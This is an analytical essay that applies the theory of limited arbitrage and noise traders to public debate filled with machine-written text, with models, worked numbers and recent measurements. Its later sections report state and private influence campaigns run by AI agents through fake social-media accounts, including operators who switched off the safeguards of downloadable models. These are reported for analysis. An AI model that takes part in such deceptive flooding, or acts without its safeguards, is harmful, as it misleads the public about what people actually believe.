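# Can informed people correct a public debate flooded with machine-generated noise?

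## How errors are supposed to get corrected, in markets and in public debate

The theory of limited arbitrage, a part of financial economics, explains why a wrong price can last even though some traders know it is wrong. Economists developed it mostly in the 1980s and 1990s in response to an older, more optimistic view that informed traders correct other people's mistakes by profiting from them. Defenders of free speech have long held a similar view that true claims prevail over false ones in public debate. AI systems now produce persuasive text at very low cost, which makes the economists' doubts relevant to public debate too. If a debate fills up with messages that carry no information about the truth, can informed people correct it, and do they gain anything by trying?

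### Prices, values and noise

The price of an asset is what a buyer pays for it today. Its fundamental value is what it is worth given what it will pay. *Information, Bubbles, and the Efficient Markets Hypothesis*, a text from Iowa State University, defines this as the present value of the asset's payments, discounted at the risk-free interest rate:

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{D_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

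Here $D_t$ is the payment in year $t$ and $r$ is the interest rate. An asset that pays $5 a year forever has a fundamental value of $100 at an interest rate of 5%. If it sells for $110, the error in its price is $10.

Arbitrage, in the broad sense, means trading against such an error to profit when the price corrects. An arbitrageur who thinks the asset is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it at $110, buying it back when the price falls to $100, returning it and keeping the difference. The sale also pushes the price down, so the arbitrageur corrects the error even if profit is the only motive.

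In the standard account, noise traders make the errors in markets. Fischer Black, an economist then at Goldman Sachs, described them in *Noise* (1986) as people who trade "on noise as if it were information". They may act on a rumour or a worthless tip, or they may simply like to trade.

Black thought that markets could not do without noise traders. Someone who knows a company well would like to trade on that knowledge, but without noise traders, only another informed person would take the other side. One of the two must be making a mistake, and if that person realizes it and declines, no trade happens. Noise traders make trade possible because they trade even when they would do better not to. With enough of them, it pays to gather information, even at some expense. Most of the time, in Black's account, noise traders as a group lose money and informed traders as a group make it.

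More noise therefore attracts more informed trading, but prices still end up less accurate, since the extra profit exists only because prices are noisier. Black gave two reasons why informed traders don't remove all the noise. Their information gives them an edge but doesn't guarantee a profit, so a bigger position means more risk. They also can't be sure that the price doesn't already reflect their information, and if it does, they are trading on noise themselves. Black still expected prices to drift back toward value, and to move faster the further they had strayed. He proposed calling a market efficient if its prices lie between half of value and twice value, and guessed that almost all markets meet this standard at least 90% of the time. This is much looser than what people usually mean when they say that markets get things right.

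### Why mistaken traders are supposed to disappear

The classic argument that markets correct themselves is older than Black's paper. Milton Friedman made it in 1953, in an essay in favour of flexible exchange rates, and Eugene Fama made it again in 1965. Friedman was answering people who feared that speculators would make currencies unstable. The Tokyo Foundation's *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets* (2010) recounts his reply that this fear is "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money". To destabilise a price, speculators have to buy when it is already high and sell when it is already low, and people who do that go broke.

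A little algebra makes the point general. Suppose a trader buys $x$ units at price $p$ (with $x$ negative for a sale) and holds the position until the price reaches the fundamental value $v$. The profit is

$$x\,(v - p).$$

Someone who buys at a price above value has a positive $x$ and a negative $v - p$, and so loses money. Someone who sells at a price below value also loses money. In both cases the trader on the other side gains exactly the amount lost, so traders who push a price back toward value profit at the expense of those who push it away.

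Markets then correct errors in two ways. At any moment, arbitrageurs trade against mistaken investors and keep the price near the asset's value. Over time, losses also move wealth from people with bad judgement to people with good judgement, so the mistaken have less and less money to move prices with. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) reports that most economists concluded that noise traders cannot affect prices much, and that if they can, they won't do so for long. Fama called such a market "efficient". *The Global Financial Crisis and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Ray Ball, 2009) quotes the original definition, under which prices at every point in time are "very good estimates of intrinsic values".

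I

t matters how long this takes. A noise trader who falls behind informed traders by 2% a year still has half of the original relative wealth after about 34 years. De Long and colleagues cite work by Stephen Figlewski from 1979, which showed that noise traders might keep most of their money for a very long time if arbitrageurs have to worry about fundamental risk, meaning the risk that the value itself changes while they wait. Selection of this kind can be real and still be too slow to help anyone who needs an accurate price this year.

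The formula also assumes that the trader holds on until the price reaches $v$. A trader who has to get out earlier, at some price $p'$, earns $x(p' - p)$, and $p'$ depends on what the crowd believes that day. De Long and colleagues built their model around the danger that the crowd will become more mistaken before it corrects itself, which they call noise trader risk.

In 1936, John Maynard Keynes described why informed traders might leave a pricing error alone even when they see it and could eventually profit from it. He compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition who must pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, where the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. Sensible entrants ignore their own taste and guess what the others will pick, knowing that the others are guessing too. In an example that the Tokyo Foundation quotes, it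 makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment that you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 in three months.

Another objection is that new speculators can destabilise prices by making them less informative for the traders already in the market. Stein showed in a 1987 paper on informational externalities that this can happen even when no one is impatient and everyone is rational and makes the best possible use of the available information.

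Malkiel (2003), who defends efficient markets in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics*, grants that they have made egregious mistakes, including the internet bubble, but believes that "true value will win out in the end". A familiar argument for free speech makes the same claim about truth.

### Truth in open debate

John Milton argued in 1644 that truth would prevail in "a free and open encounter" with falsehood, and John Stuart Mill gave open debate its best-known defence in *On Liberty* in 1859. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes added the comparison with markets in 1919, in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States*, where the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Russian immigrants who had distributed leaflets against American intervention in Russia. Holmes wrote that people reach the good they want better by "free trade in ideas", and that the best test of truth is the power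 of a thought "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". The phrase "market place of ideas" entered the Court's opinions in 1953, in a concurrence by Justice William O. Douglas.

Schroeder, writing in the Rutgers law review, points out that Holmes gave no source for the marketplace metaphor and never used it again, although it became the Court's dominant rationale for broad protection of speech. Holmes was more careful than many who quote the dissent. He called the constitutional theory "an experiment", and he was arguing against government suppression of opinions. One can agree with him that officials are bad judges of truth without believing that truth usually wins, or that it wins quickly.

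Holmes's passage describes a competition but gives no mechanism for correcting errors. In Friedman's account, people who are wrong lose money to people who are right, and their influence on the price shrinks with their wealth. Holmes named no equivalent loss, and someone who wins an audience by spreading a false claim may end up with more influence than before.

### Bots and high-frequency traders

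Renée DiResta, a former trader at the firm Jane Street, compared markets and public debate in *There are bots. Look around*, an essay published on Ribbonfarm in May 2017. The title adapts a remark about idiots that Larry Summers, one of De Long's co-authors, made against the theory of efficient markets. DiResta argued that finance had already gone through what social media were going through. Computers had made markets faster, cheaper and more open, but had also given manipulators new tools.

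The comparison works best for particular tricks. High-frequency trading is very rapid trading by computer, with huge numbers of orders and very short holding periods. Some of it, such as arbitrage, is useful, but some is abusive. In quote stuffing, a trader floods a stock with thousands of orders and cancellations to slow down and confuse other traders. DiResta compares this to a swarm of bots that floods a hashtag until nobody can follow the conversation. In spoofing, a trader places orders intending to cancel them, so that others see demand that isn't there. Networks of fake accounts do much the same when they imitate a grassroots movement.

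In finance, somebody was responsible for dealing with abusive strategies. The Securities and Exchange Commission and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, acted against them, and some exchanges banned particular ones. By contrast, DiResta wrote of public debate that "it's no one's job to regulate this", and she proposed that technology companies set up a self-regulatory body.

Debate also lacks a risk that deters some deception in markets. Another trader may accept a spoofer's fake order before it is cancelled, and the spoofer then has to pay for it. A fake account that praises a false claim runs no comparable risk. One reader commented under the essay that human bubbles had done more damage than algorithms, and that political parties had spread misinformation since they began. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat noise as a machine invention, but it doesn't settle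 what happens when noise becomes much cheaper to make.

DiResta wrote the essay before language models could produce fluent argument on request, and the bots in it mostly spread and amplify messages. AI systems can now write the messages as well. In public debate, machine-generated noise is AI-written text that moves opinion without carrying information about the truth. Such noise can be accidental. In DiResta's example from finance, the firm Knight released an outdated test program into the live market, setting off thousands of rapid trades that had nothing to do with the companies concerned. Not all machine-written text is noise, since an AI system that writes accurate corrections is closer to an arbitrage program.

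### Carrying the argument over

To apply the market argument to debate, one has to say what plays the part of prices, trades and money.

| In a market | In public debate |
|---|---|
| Price | Prevailing opinion, or consensus |
| Fundamental value | The true answer |
| Trade | Public statement |
| Noise trader | Someone who passes on noise as if it were information |
| Arbitrageur | Corrector: an informed person who publicly opposes an error |
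| Capital | The corrector's money, attention and reputation |
| Settlement | The day the truth becomes known |

Public debate has no settlement in the financial sense, because the truth may come out late or never, and even when it does, nobody pays the people who were right. Someone who knows that a claim is false can also contradict it, but cannot bet against it and profit.

With those counterparts in place, the case for expecting debate to correct itself comes down to six premises:

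1. Errors cancel out, or the informed can see them.
2. Opposing an error is not too risky.
3. Correctors can hold out until the truth shows.
4. Being right earns correctors more than correcting costs them.
5. Corrections reach the misled and change their minds.
6. Sources that err lose influence.

Under premise 1, prevailing opinion can end up roughly right in two ways. If some people overstate a danger about as much as others understate it, their errors can cancel out without anyone correcting them, and premises 2 to 5 hardly matter. If the errors lean the same way, somebody has to notice them, and premises 2 to 5 all have to hold to a fair degree. For example, a scientist who spots a false claim will leave it uncorrected if she fears the backlash (premise 2), runs out of patience or funding before the evidence arrives (premise 3), or has nothing to gain from the effort (premise 4).

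According to Econlib, an online economics library, Fama himself came to treat market efficiency as a matter of degree, which depends on the costs of trading and of obtaining information. Correction in public debate presumably varies too, from fast on some questions to hopeless on others, depending on how easily people can check the claims.

Premise 5 has no real equivalent in finance. An arbitrageur doesn't have to persuade anyone, because a large enough sale lowers the price even if every noise trader still believes the asset is a bargain. In public debate, the prevailing opinion consists of what people believe, so a corrector has to reach them and change their minds, which money can't do directly.

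Premise 6 applies Friedman's selection argument to speakers. In a market, traders who make mistakes lose money, and with less money they move prices less, whether or not anyone remembers the mistakes. A speaker's influence depends on an audience, so errors reduce it only if the audience finds out about them, remembers who made them, and cares about them.

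## Which kinds of noise cancel out and which do not

Premise 1 is that errors cancel out, or that informed people can see them. Whether errors cancel depends mostly on how one person's error relates to another's. Suppose a thousand people estimate how many deaths a new disease will cause. If each of them misremembers a different figure, their errors are independent, and the high guesses roughly offset the low ones. If they have all read the same mistaken newspaper article, they share an error, and asking more people who read it doesn't help. If someone fills the debate with reassuring messages to make the disease look harmless, the noise is directed, meaning that someone chose which way it would push the estimates. Directed noise can become a shared error when honest people repeat it.

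### Why a large group can be right when its members are not

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the oldest version of the cancellation argument in 1785. Suppose voters face a yes-or-no question, each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and they err independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Even if each voter is right only 51% of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 voters about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 49% of the time, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

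The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro applied similar reasoning to public opinion in *The Rational Public* (1992). They granted that most Americans know little about politics and that many give pollsters unstable answers. But if those answers scatter at random around people's underlying views, the average can still be stable and sensible. In half a century of polls, Page and Shapiro found that the public's policy preferences mostly held steady and, when they changed, usually did so for understandable reasons.

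As an extreme example, suppose 99% of a million voters know nothing and flip a coin, while the other 10,000 know the right answer. The coin-flippers typically leave one side ahead by only about a thousand votes, so the 10,000 informed voters decide the result practically every time, without having to persuade anyone.

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, objected in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' errors are systematic. Suppose the uninformed voters in the example lean slightly the wrong way, by 51 to 49, instead of flipping a fair coin. The wrong side then wins by 504,900 votes to 495,100, even though every informed voter chooses the right side.

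Caplan's main evidence was a 1996 survey that put the same questions about the economy to about 1,500 members of the American public and 250 economists. The public was more suspicious of markets and foreign trade, and more pessimistic. For example, many people blamed the economy's troubles on foreign aid, and hardly any economists did. Most of the gap remained after Caplan adjusted for income, job security and ideology, so it wasn't mainly because the economists were richer or more conservative. The economists could still have been wrong, since people with the same training can share an error. But if they were right, the public's errors are unlikely to have been random.

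Page and Shapiro knew that cancellation has limits. They discussed cases in which officials who controlled information, especially about foreign affairs, misled the public as a whole. So the dispute is partly about how common such cases are, which probably varies by topic.

### What correlation does to an average

Suppose $n$ people each make an estimate, that each person's error has variance $s^2$, and that the errors of any two people have correlation $c$. To get the variance of the average, add up each person's own variance ($n$ terms) and the covariance of each person with every other ($n(n-1)$ terms), then divide by $n^2$:

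$$\frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\,c\,s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left[\frac{1-c}{n} + c\right]$$

As $n$ grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks toward zero but $c$ stays where it is. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which is roughly how far off the average will typically be. With $s = 1$, it comes to:

| Number of people | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.01$ | $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
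| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

A correlation of 0.1 between people's errors would be hardly noticeable in any two people. With that correlation, the average of a thousand people's estimates is only about as accurate as the average of ten people's estimates with independent errors, and adding another 999,000 people makes almost no difference.

Directed noise needs a different calculation, since it shifts the average instead of making it more variable. If a share $m$ of the voices in a debate is shifted by an amount $b$, the average moves by

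$$m \times b$$

and the number of voices doesn't matter at all. If 5% of voices overstate a danger by 2 units, the average is too high by 0.1. Among a thousand otherwise independent voices, that is about three standard errors. Among a million, it is a hundred standard errors, so anyone who judges the average by the size of the crowd will be far more confident in the same wrong answer.

Someone who wants to raise $m$ can add messages. In a debate with 900 genuine messages, 100 planted ones make up 10% of the total, and 900 make up half. Cheap machine-written text matters here mainly because planting that many messages used to require many hired writers.

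Nobody literally averages the opinions in a debate, and some ways of summarizing them are harder to manipulate than an average. The median, or middle opinion, depends only on how many opinions fall on each side of it. If genuine opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and planted messages at one extreme make up 5% of the total, the median moves by only about 0.07, however extreme the messages are. A reader who ignores outliers gets some of this protection. The protection weakens as the planted share grows and disappears once planted messages make up half of the debate.

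The financial theory depends on the same distinction. In the model of De Long and colleagues, all noise traders misjudge the asset by the same amount in any given period. If their mistakes were independent, their trades would largely cancel and pose little risk to arbitrageurs. The theory also requires the mistakes to extend across the market. If noise traders made unrelated mistakes about many small assets, arbitrageurs could spread their money over all of them and correct the errors at little risk.

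### How alike machine-written texts are

Errors in machine-written text are probably correlated, because a huge number of people use a small number of models. If a thousand people ask the same model the same question and post its answers, the thousand messages readers see will express something much closer to one opinion than to a thousand independent ones.

Switching to another company's model helps less than one might hope. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Liwei Jiang and colleagues found similar uniformity in open-ended writing that year. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each,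 most of the answers compared it to a river or a weaver.

Neither result gives a value of $c$ for public debate. Exam questions and metaphors differ a lot from political claims, and people can tell a model which side to argue for. But both results suggest that machine-written text behaves more like a single shared source than like many independent ones.

Relying on a shared source can make the average more accurate if the source is good enough. If a thousand people have $s = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, as in the table, their average is typically off by 0.32. If they all instead repeat what a fairly accurate model tells them, $s$ might fall to 0.3 while $c$ rises to 0.9, and the average would typically be off by about 0.28. Correlated text does the most damage on questions that the models get wrong, because few people are then judging independently enough to offset the error.

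### How much machine-written text there is

The best measurement so far covers the public web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, in snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. The researchers ran AI-text detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often the detectors wrongly flagged pages from before 2022, when hardly any text came from language models. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

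The growth was uneven. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the Financial Times, and on 27.5% of pages in the least central group, made up of small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. Differences in language, page length and type of web address explain little of this gap.

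In the formula above, $m$ should be measured among the voices people hear, which can differ greatly from the pages that exist. PageRank roughly models attention by estimating how much time someone who follows links at random would spend on each site. Since AI text is rarest on the most central sites, its share of what people read on the web is probably below 24%. But Common Crawl misses most of what people post on Facebook, TikTok or WhatsApp, where much public debate happens.

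*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and co-authors, 2026) used a stricter definition. It counted only English-language sites whose informational text is mostly machine-generated, and tried to leave out those where people had used a model to polish their own writing. Such sites made up 20.9% of its Common Crawl sample from January to July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. In 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, 13.6% of the sites that could be classified were mostly machine-written, and about two-thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the top 20 results. The true figures are probably higher, because the detector misses text from the newest models.

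None of this shows how much of the text is false. Visokay and colleagues count a page even if a model only revised it, so a doctor's accurate leaflet adds to the 24% if a chatbot tidied it up. Most of the growth also seems to have little to do with politics. In a study by He and Govindan, mostly machine-written sites sold goods and services more often than other sites did, and appeared to make their money from one-off visits. Many also shared an owner, which is another reason not to treat each site as an independent voice.

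### How much deliberate flooding there is

Evidence on directed noise is much thinner, and the accounts conflict. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, September 2026) is the most alarming. It reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents to run influence campaigns on social media. These agents are bots that can operate software and complete tasks on their own. According to US officials and security researchers, hundreds of them opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. The operators used Chinese models that anyone can download, and in most cases had switched off the safeguards.

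A longer version of the story, published elsewhere as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), makes the campaigns look less formidable. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes against the Republican Party. They had nearly 80,000 followers, a small audience in a country the size of the United States. The officials and researchers called the campaigns crude.

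One of the Israeli campaigns came from IntelEye, a firm in Tel Aviv, and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Equal amounts of noise on the two sides would cancel in an average, but could still make the public look more divided than it is. IntelEye denies that it runs influence campaigns. In the Jerusalem Post's September 2026 summary of the investigation, one of the firm's founders described the work as defensive research. The founder said the firm had bought 10,000 accounts and given agents control of them, so the agents apparently did not have to open their own. The founder added that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked and that the agents' attempts to boost engagement weren't very successful.

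By contrast, Two Six Technologies, an American defence contractor, concluded from its own tracking of inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts on X that their operators had not widely adopted AI agents to create accounts. The number of accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase, and operators mostly reused old accounts for new campaigns. The accounts also halved their posting between 2024 and 2026.

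The two reports are compatible if the Times found early experiments and Two Six measured normal practice. They also differ in scope, since Two Six looked at only one platform and left out Iran and private firms. And a count of known fake accounts will miss those that pass as real people, which is the kind better AI would produce.

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, published in October, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. (The lead author, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, is not the legal scholar who wrote about Holmes.) Much of the apparent disagreement with the Times comes from definitions. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a group of agents that keep lasting identities or roles, coordinate, divide up tasks and adapt to what happens. A few hundred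 agents that open accounts and post memes might not meet that definition, and even if they did, a handful of crude campaigns is not "at scale". The researchers expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying judgement and local knowledge while AI provides volume and translation.

The cases OpenAI has exposed fit that expectation. Its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT. The Russian one ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's news post *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They did use it for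 some fakes, including supposedly leaked documents (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). But much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

OpenAI still rated this operation Category 5 on an impact scale of one to six, and it was the first at that level the company had disrupted. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists, which is also a small number for machine-written text. In both cases the operators tried to get into channels that people already trusted. A single newspaper article can reach more readers than thousands of posts from accounts that nobody follows, so the number of messages is a poor guide to $m$.

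OpenAI's cases are a skewed sample, however. The company can see how people use its own models and ban them for misuse, but it can't see what they do with models they download and run on their own computers, as the operators in the Times investigation did. Anyone who wants to flood a platform with thousands of fake accounts has good reason to choose a model of that kind, so OpenAI's reports would probably show few floods even if floods were common.

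Outside researchers have trouble filling the gap. Olejnik and Schroeder (2026), in *IO Factory*, point out that platforms restrict access to their data, that the data are fragmented, and that important signals may become clear only after a campaign is over. They built a simulation for this reason, but a simulation can't show how many campaigns exist. The available evidence supports the claim that states and private firms have tried autonomous flooding, but not that planted messages make up a large share of any national debate. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of such campaigns, but treats it as unsettled whether they change anyone's opinion.

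### Whether informed people can see the error

If errors don't cancel, premise 1 can still hold because informed people notice them. They don't have to work out which messages came from a machine, which is hard to do. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of websites are mostly machine-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others. About one in six of its flags will then be wrong, even if it catches every machine-written site. Their method does better by combining 15 pages from each site, but a reader looking at a short comment from a stranger has much less text to judge from.

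An epidemiologist can recognize a false claim about a vaccine no matter who wrote it. When some people have good evidence about the answer, as in this case, the second half of premise 1 seems fairly likely to hold. It is less likely to hold when the experts rely on the same mistaken source as everyone else or ask the same model.

The epidemiologist can't easily see how many people believe the claim. Fifty accounts that repeat it may belong to fifty worried parents or to one operator, and the local staff of the Russian research centre apparently couldn't tell who was behind their own employer. Schroeder and colleagues warn that journalists, election monitors and policymakers who use social media to judge public opinion may mistake a fabricated consensus for the national view. A corrector can make the same mistake, and knows even less about how many accounts will repeat the claim next week.

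## Why informed traders bet too little against noise

An epidemiologist who publicly calls a claim false takes a risk even if she is sure of the facts, because she can't know what the crowd will believe next month. Premise 2 is that opposing an error is not too risky. De Long and colleagues built a market model in which that premise is false. They excluded every risk to an informed trader except a change in noise traders' opinions, then worked out what happens to the price and who makes money.

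### Two assets that ought to cost the same

The model has two assets, and both pay the same dividend $r$ every period forever. People can exchange one unit of the safe asset for one unit of consumption goods, or the reverse, at any time, so its price is always 1 and $r$ is the riskless interest rate. The risky asset has a fixed supply of one unit per person, and its price can move. Its fundamental value is also 1 because it pays the same dividends. If all traders were informed, the two assets would sell for the same price.

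Each person lives for two periods. The young divide their money between the two assets, and when they are old, they sell what they hold to the next generation and spend the proceeds. Under this setup, which economists call an overlapping-generations model, nobody can wait for the price to recover. Informed traders with longer lives would bring the price closer to 1.

A share $\mu$ of the traders are noise traders. Each period, they all overestimate the next price by the same amount $\rho$, which comes from a normal distribution with mean $\rho^*$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A positive $\rho^*$ means they are optimistic on average. They judge the risk correctly and are wrong only about the expected price. The remaining traders are informed. They know how mistaken the noise traders are today, but not how mistaken the next generation will be.

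A noise trader needn't be foolish. *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1987) imagines someone who receives a tip. If the tip reflects real knowledge, acting on it is profitable. If the tip is worthless and the market is efficient, the price is fair anyway, and acting on the tip only adds some risk. So it seems sensible to invest at least a little. People may pass on rumours for much the same reason, since a true warning helps their friends and a false one seems harmless.

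Everyone in the model dislikes risk, and chooses a portfolio to maximize expected wealth minus $\gamma$ times the variance of wealth. Let $p$ be today's price, $p'$ the next period's price and $\sigma_p^2$ the variance of $p'$. An informed trader then buys

$$\lambda_i = \frac{r + E[p'] - (1+r)\,p}{2\gamma\sigma_p^2}$$

units of the risky asset. The numerator is the dividend plus the expected resale price, minus what the same money would have grown to in the safe asset. The denominator makes the position smaller when the resale price is harder to predict. Noise traders use the same formula but add their mistake $\rho$ to the numerator, so each of them buys $\rho/(2\gamma\sigma_p^2)$ more units than an informed trader does.

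### What noise does to the price

Together, the traders have to hold exactly the one unit per person that exists. Setting total demand equal to that supply gives

$$p = \frac{r + E[p'] + \mu\rho - 2\gamma\sigma_p^2}{1+r}.$$

Only $\rho$ changes from one period to the next, so the variance of the price is $\sigma_p^2 = \mu^2\sigma^2/(1+r)^2$. If prices follow the same pattern in every period, the solution is

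$$p = 1 + \frac{\mu(\rho-\rho^*)}{1+r} + \frac{\mu\rho^*}{r} - \frac{2\gamma\mu^2\sigma^2}{r(1+r)^2}.$$

The 1 is the fundamental value, and the terms after it come from noise traders. The term with $\rho-\rho^*$ reflects their mood today, raising the price when they are more optimistic than usual and lowering it when they are less optimistic. The term $\mu\rho^*/r$ reflects their average mood. It is divided by $r$ instead of $1+r$ because the average error recurs in every generation, so today's buyers pay extra partly because they expect tomorrow's buyers to do the same.

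The final term, which De Long and colleagues call the heart of the model, lowers the price. Informed traders know that the risky asset pays exactly what the safe one pays, but they will have to sell it at a price that depends on the next generation's mood. They will take that risk only if they can buy the asset at a lower price. Noise traders "create their own space", in the paper's phrase, because their unpredictability discourages people from betting against them.

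Suppose that $r = 0.5$, $2\gamma = 100$ and $\rho^* = \sigma = 0.1$, and half of all traders are noise traders. (A 50% interest rate is reasonable for a long period, since 2% a year compounds to about 49% over 20 years.) The noise traders' average optimism raises the price by 0.10, but the risk they create lowers it by 0.22. The average price is therefore about 0.88, even though the asset is worth 1 and the noise traders usually think it is worth more than it costs.

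At that price, an informed trader can expect to earn about 57% per period on the risky asset, against 50% on the safe one. She still buys only 0.55 units on average, while each noise trader holds 1.45. If she knew she could resell at 0.88, she would want to borrow as much as she could to buy more. She holds back because the resale price is uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

With fewer noise traders, the price is much closer to its correct value. At $\mu = 0.3$, optimism adds 0.06 and risk subtracts 0.08, for an average price of 0.98. The risk term depends on the square of $\mu$, so it shrinks faster than the number of noise traders.

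### How mistaken traders can earn more

Friedman expected noise traders to lose money to informed ones. To check this in the model, multiply the extra amount that a noise trader holds, $\rho/(2\gamma\sigma_p^2)$, by what each unit is expected to earn beyond the safe return, which works out to $2\gamma\sigma_p^2 - \mu\rho$. The average over all possible moods is the noise traders' advantage in expected returns:

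$$\rho^* - \frac{(1+r)^2\,(\rho^{*2}+\sigma^2)}{2\gamma\mu\sigma^2}$$

De Long and colleagues attribute this difference to four effects. First, noise traders who are optimistic on average hold more of the risky asset, so they collect more of the reward for bearing risk. This is the first $\rho^*$ in the formula. Second, their optimism pushes up the price, which reduces that reward. This price pressure effect appears as $\rho^{*2}$. Third, they buy most when other noise traders are also buying, and tend to sell after the mood has passed. This is Friedman's buying high and selling low, and it appears as $\sigma^2$ in the numerator. Fourth, as noise and risk aversion increase, informed traders bet less heavily against noise traders, who therefore lose less through their mistakes. This create space effect appears in the denominator.

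| Effect on noise traders' relative return | $\mu = 0.3$ | $\mu = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Holding more of the risky asset | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| Price pressure | −0.075 | −0.045 |
| Buying high and selling low | −0.075 | −0.045 |
| Total | −0.050 | +0.010 |

The table has no separate row for the create space effect because that effect explains why the losses are smaller in the right-hand column. With these numbers, noise traders earn more than informed traders when they make up over 45% of the market. Below that share, they earn less, as Friedman argued.

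Whether noise traders earn more than informed traders depends on how optimistic they are. If they are pessimistic on average, they hold less of the asset than informed traders do and always earn less. If they are too optimistic, they overpay and also earn less. At $\mu = 0.5$ and the other values above, they earn more only if $\rho^*$ is between about 0.06 and 0.16. So the model is a counterexample to the claim that noise traders must earn less, but it doesn't show that they usually earn more.

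Noise traders earn higher returns but are still worse off than informed traders. They take on more risk than they would if they understood the asset, so their expected utility, calculated with the true odds, is lower. In the example with $\mu = 0.5$, each noise trader earns 0.01 more on average but would need another 0.09 to be as well off as an informed trader.

De Long and colleagues also concede that noise traders might end up poor. Their high average return could come from a small chance of great wealth and a large chance of very little, and the model doesn't track how wealth builds up over many generations. In a later model where noise traders don't affect prices, the same four economists found that some kinds of noise traders can, with a probability close to one, end up with a large share of all wealth (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991). This gives less reason to expect noise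 traders to end up poor, but they still might when noise moves prices, because betting is then riskier for everyone.

Informed traders gain from the presence of noise traders. They can still put everything into the safe asset and earn $r$, and noise gives them an additional opportunity that they are free to ignore. The people who owned the risky asset when the noise traders first appeared bear the loss. In the example, its price would drop from 1 to 0.88. The model therefore predicts that informed traders stay in the market and profit, but trade too cautiously to correct the price.

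### How far to trust the model

Mark Loewenstein and Gregory Willard argued that the mathematical results depend on assuming that traders can borrow unlimited amounts and that the price of an asset that always pays dividends can fall below zero. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Limits of Investor behavior* (2007), they showed that the price returns to the right value if there are plausible limits on borrowing and prices can't go negative.

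Bhushan, Brown and Mello (1997), in *Do Noise Traders “Create Their Own Space?”*, objected that the model produces a unique noisy price only under strong assumptions. Noise traders must be right about volatility but wrong about returns, and they must be able to take infinitely large positions. Without these assumptions, several noisy outcomes can exist alongside one in which the price is correct. De Long and colleagues acknowledged one such case in a footnote about noise traders who choose how much to buy without regard to the price.

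More than one outcome is possible because the price depends on what traders expect. If everyone expects the price to be 1 tomorrow, informed traders face no resale risk today, so they bet without limit and the price is 1. If everyone expects it to swing, they bet too cautiously to stop it from swinging. Experts who disagree with a popular claim may face a similar situation, since speaking up is fairly safe for each of them if the others do too, but much riskier alone.

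These objections are a good reason not to treat 0.88 as a forecast. They weaken the general idea that fear of the crowd limits arbitrage less, because real prices show the same pattern. *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies* (De Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk, 2009) examines 12 pairs of companies, such as Royal Dutch and Shell, that had agreed to operate as one business and share the cash flows in a fixed ratio. The two sets of shares in each pair closely match the model's two assets. From 1980 to 2002, their prices were out of line by an average of 4% to 12%, depending on the pair, and by more than 15% at some point in every pair.

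Buying the cheaper share and selling the more expensive one short earned up to almost 10% a year after costs and adjustment for market-wide risk. But the price gap often widened before it closed, and the strategy produced frequent large losses. In six cases the companies later announced that they would merge the two sets of shares. That ended the uncertainty about whether the prices would converge, and the gap narrowed sharply around the announcement. For ordinary cross-listed shares, which traders can convert into one another, the gap is typically below 1%.

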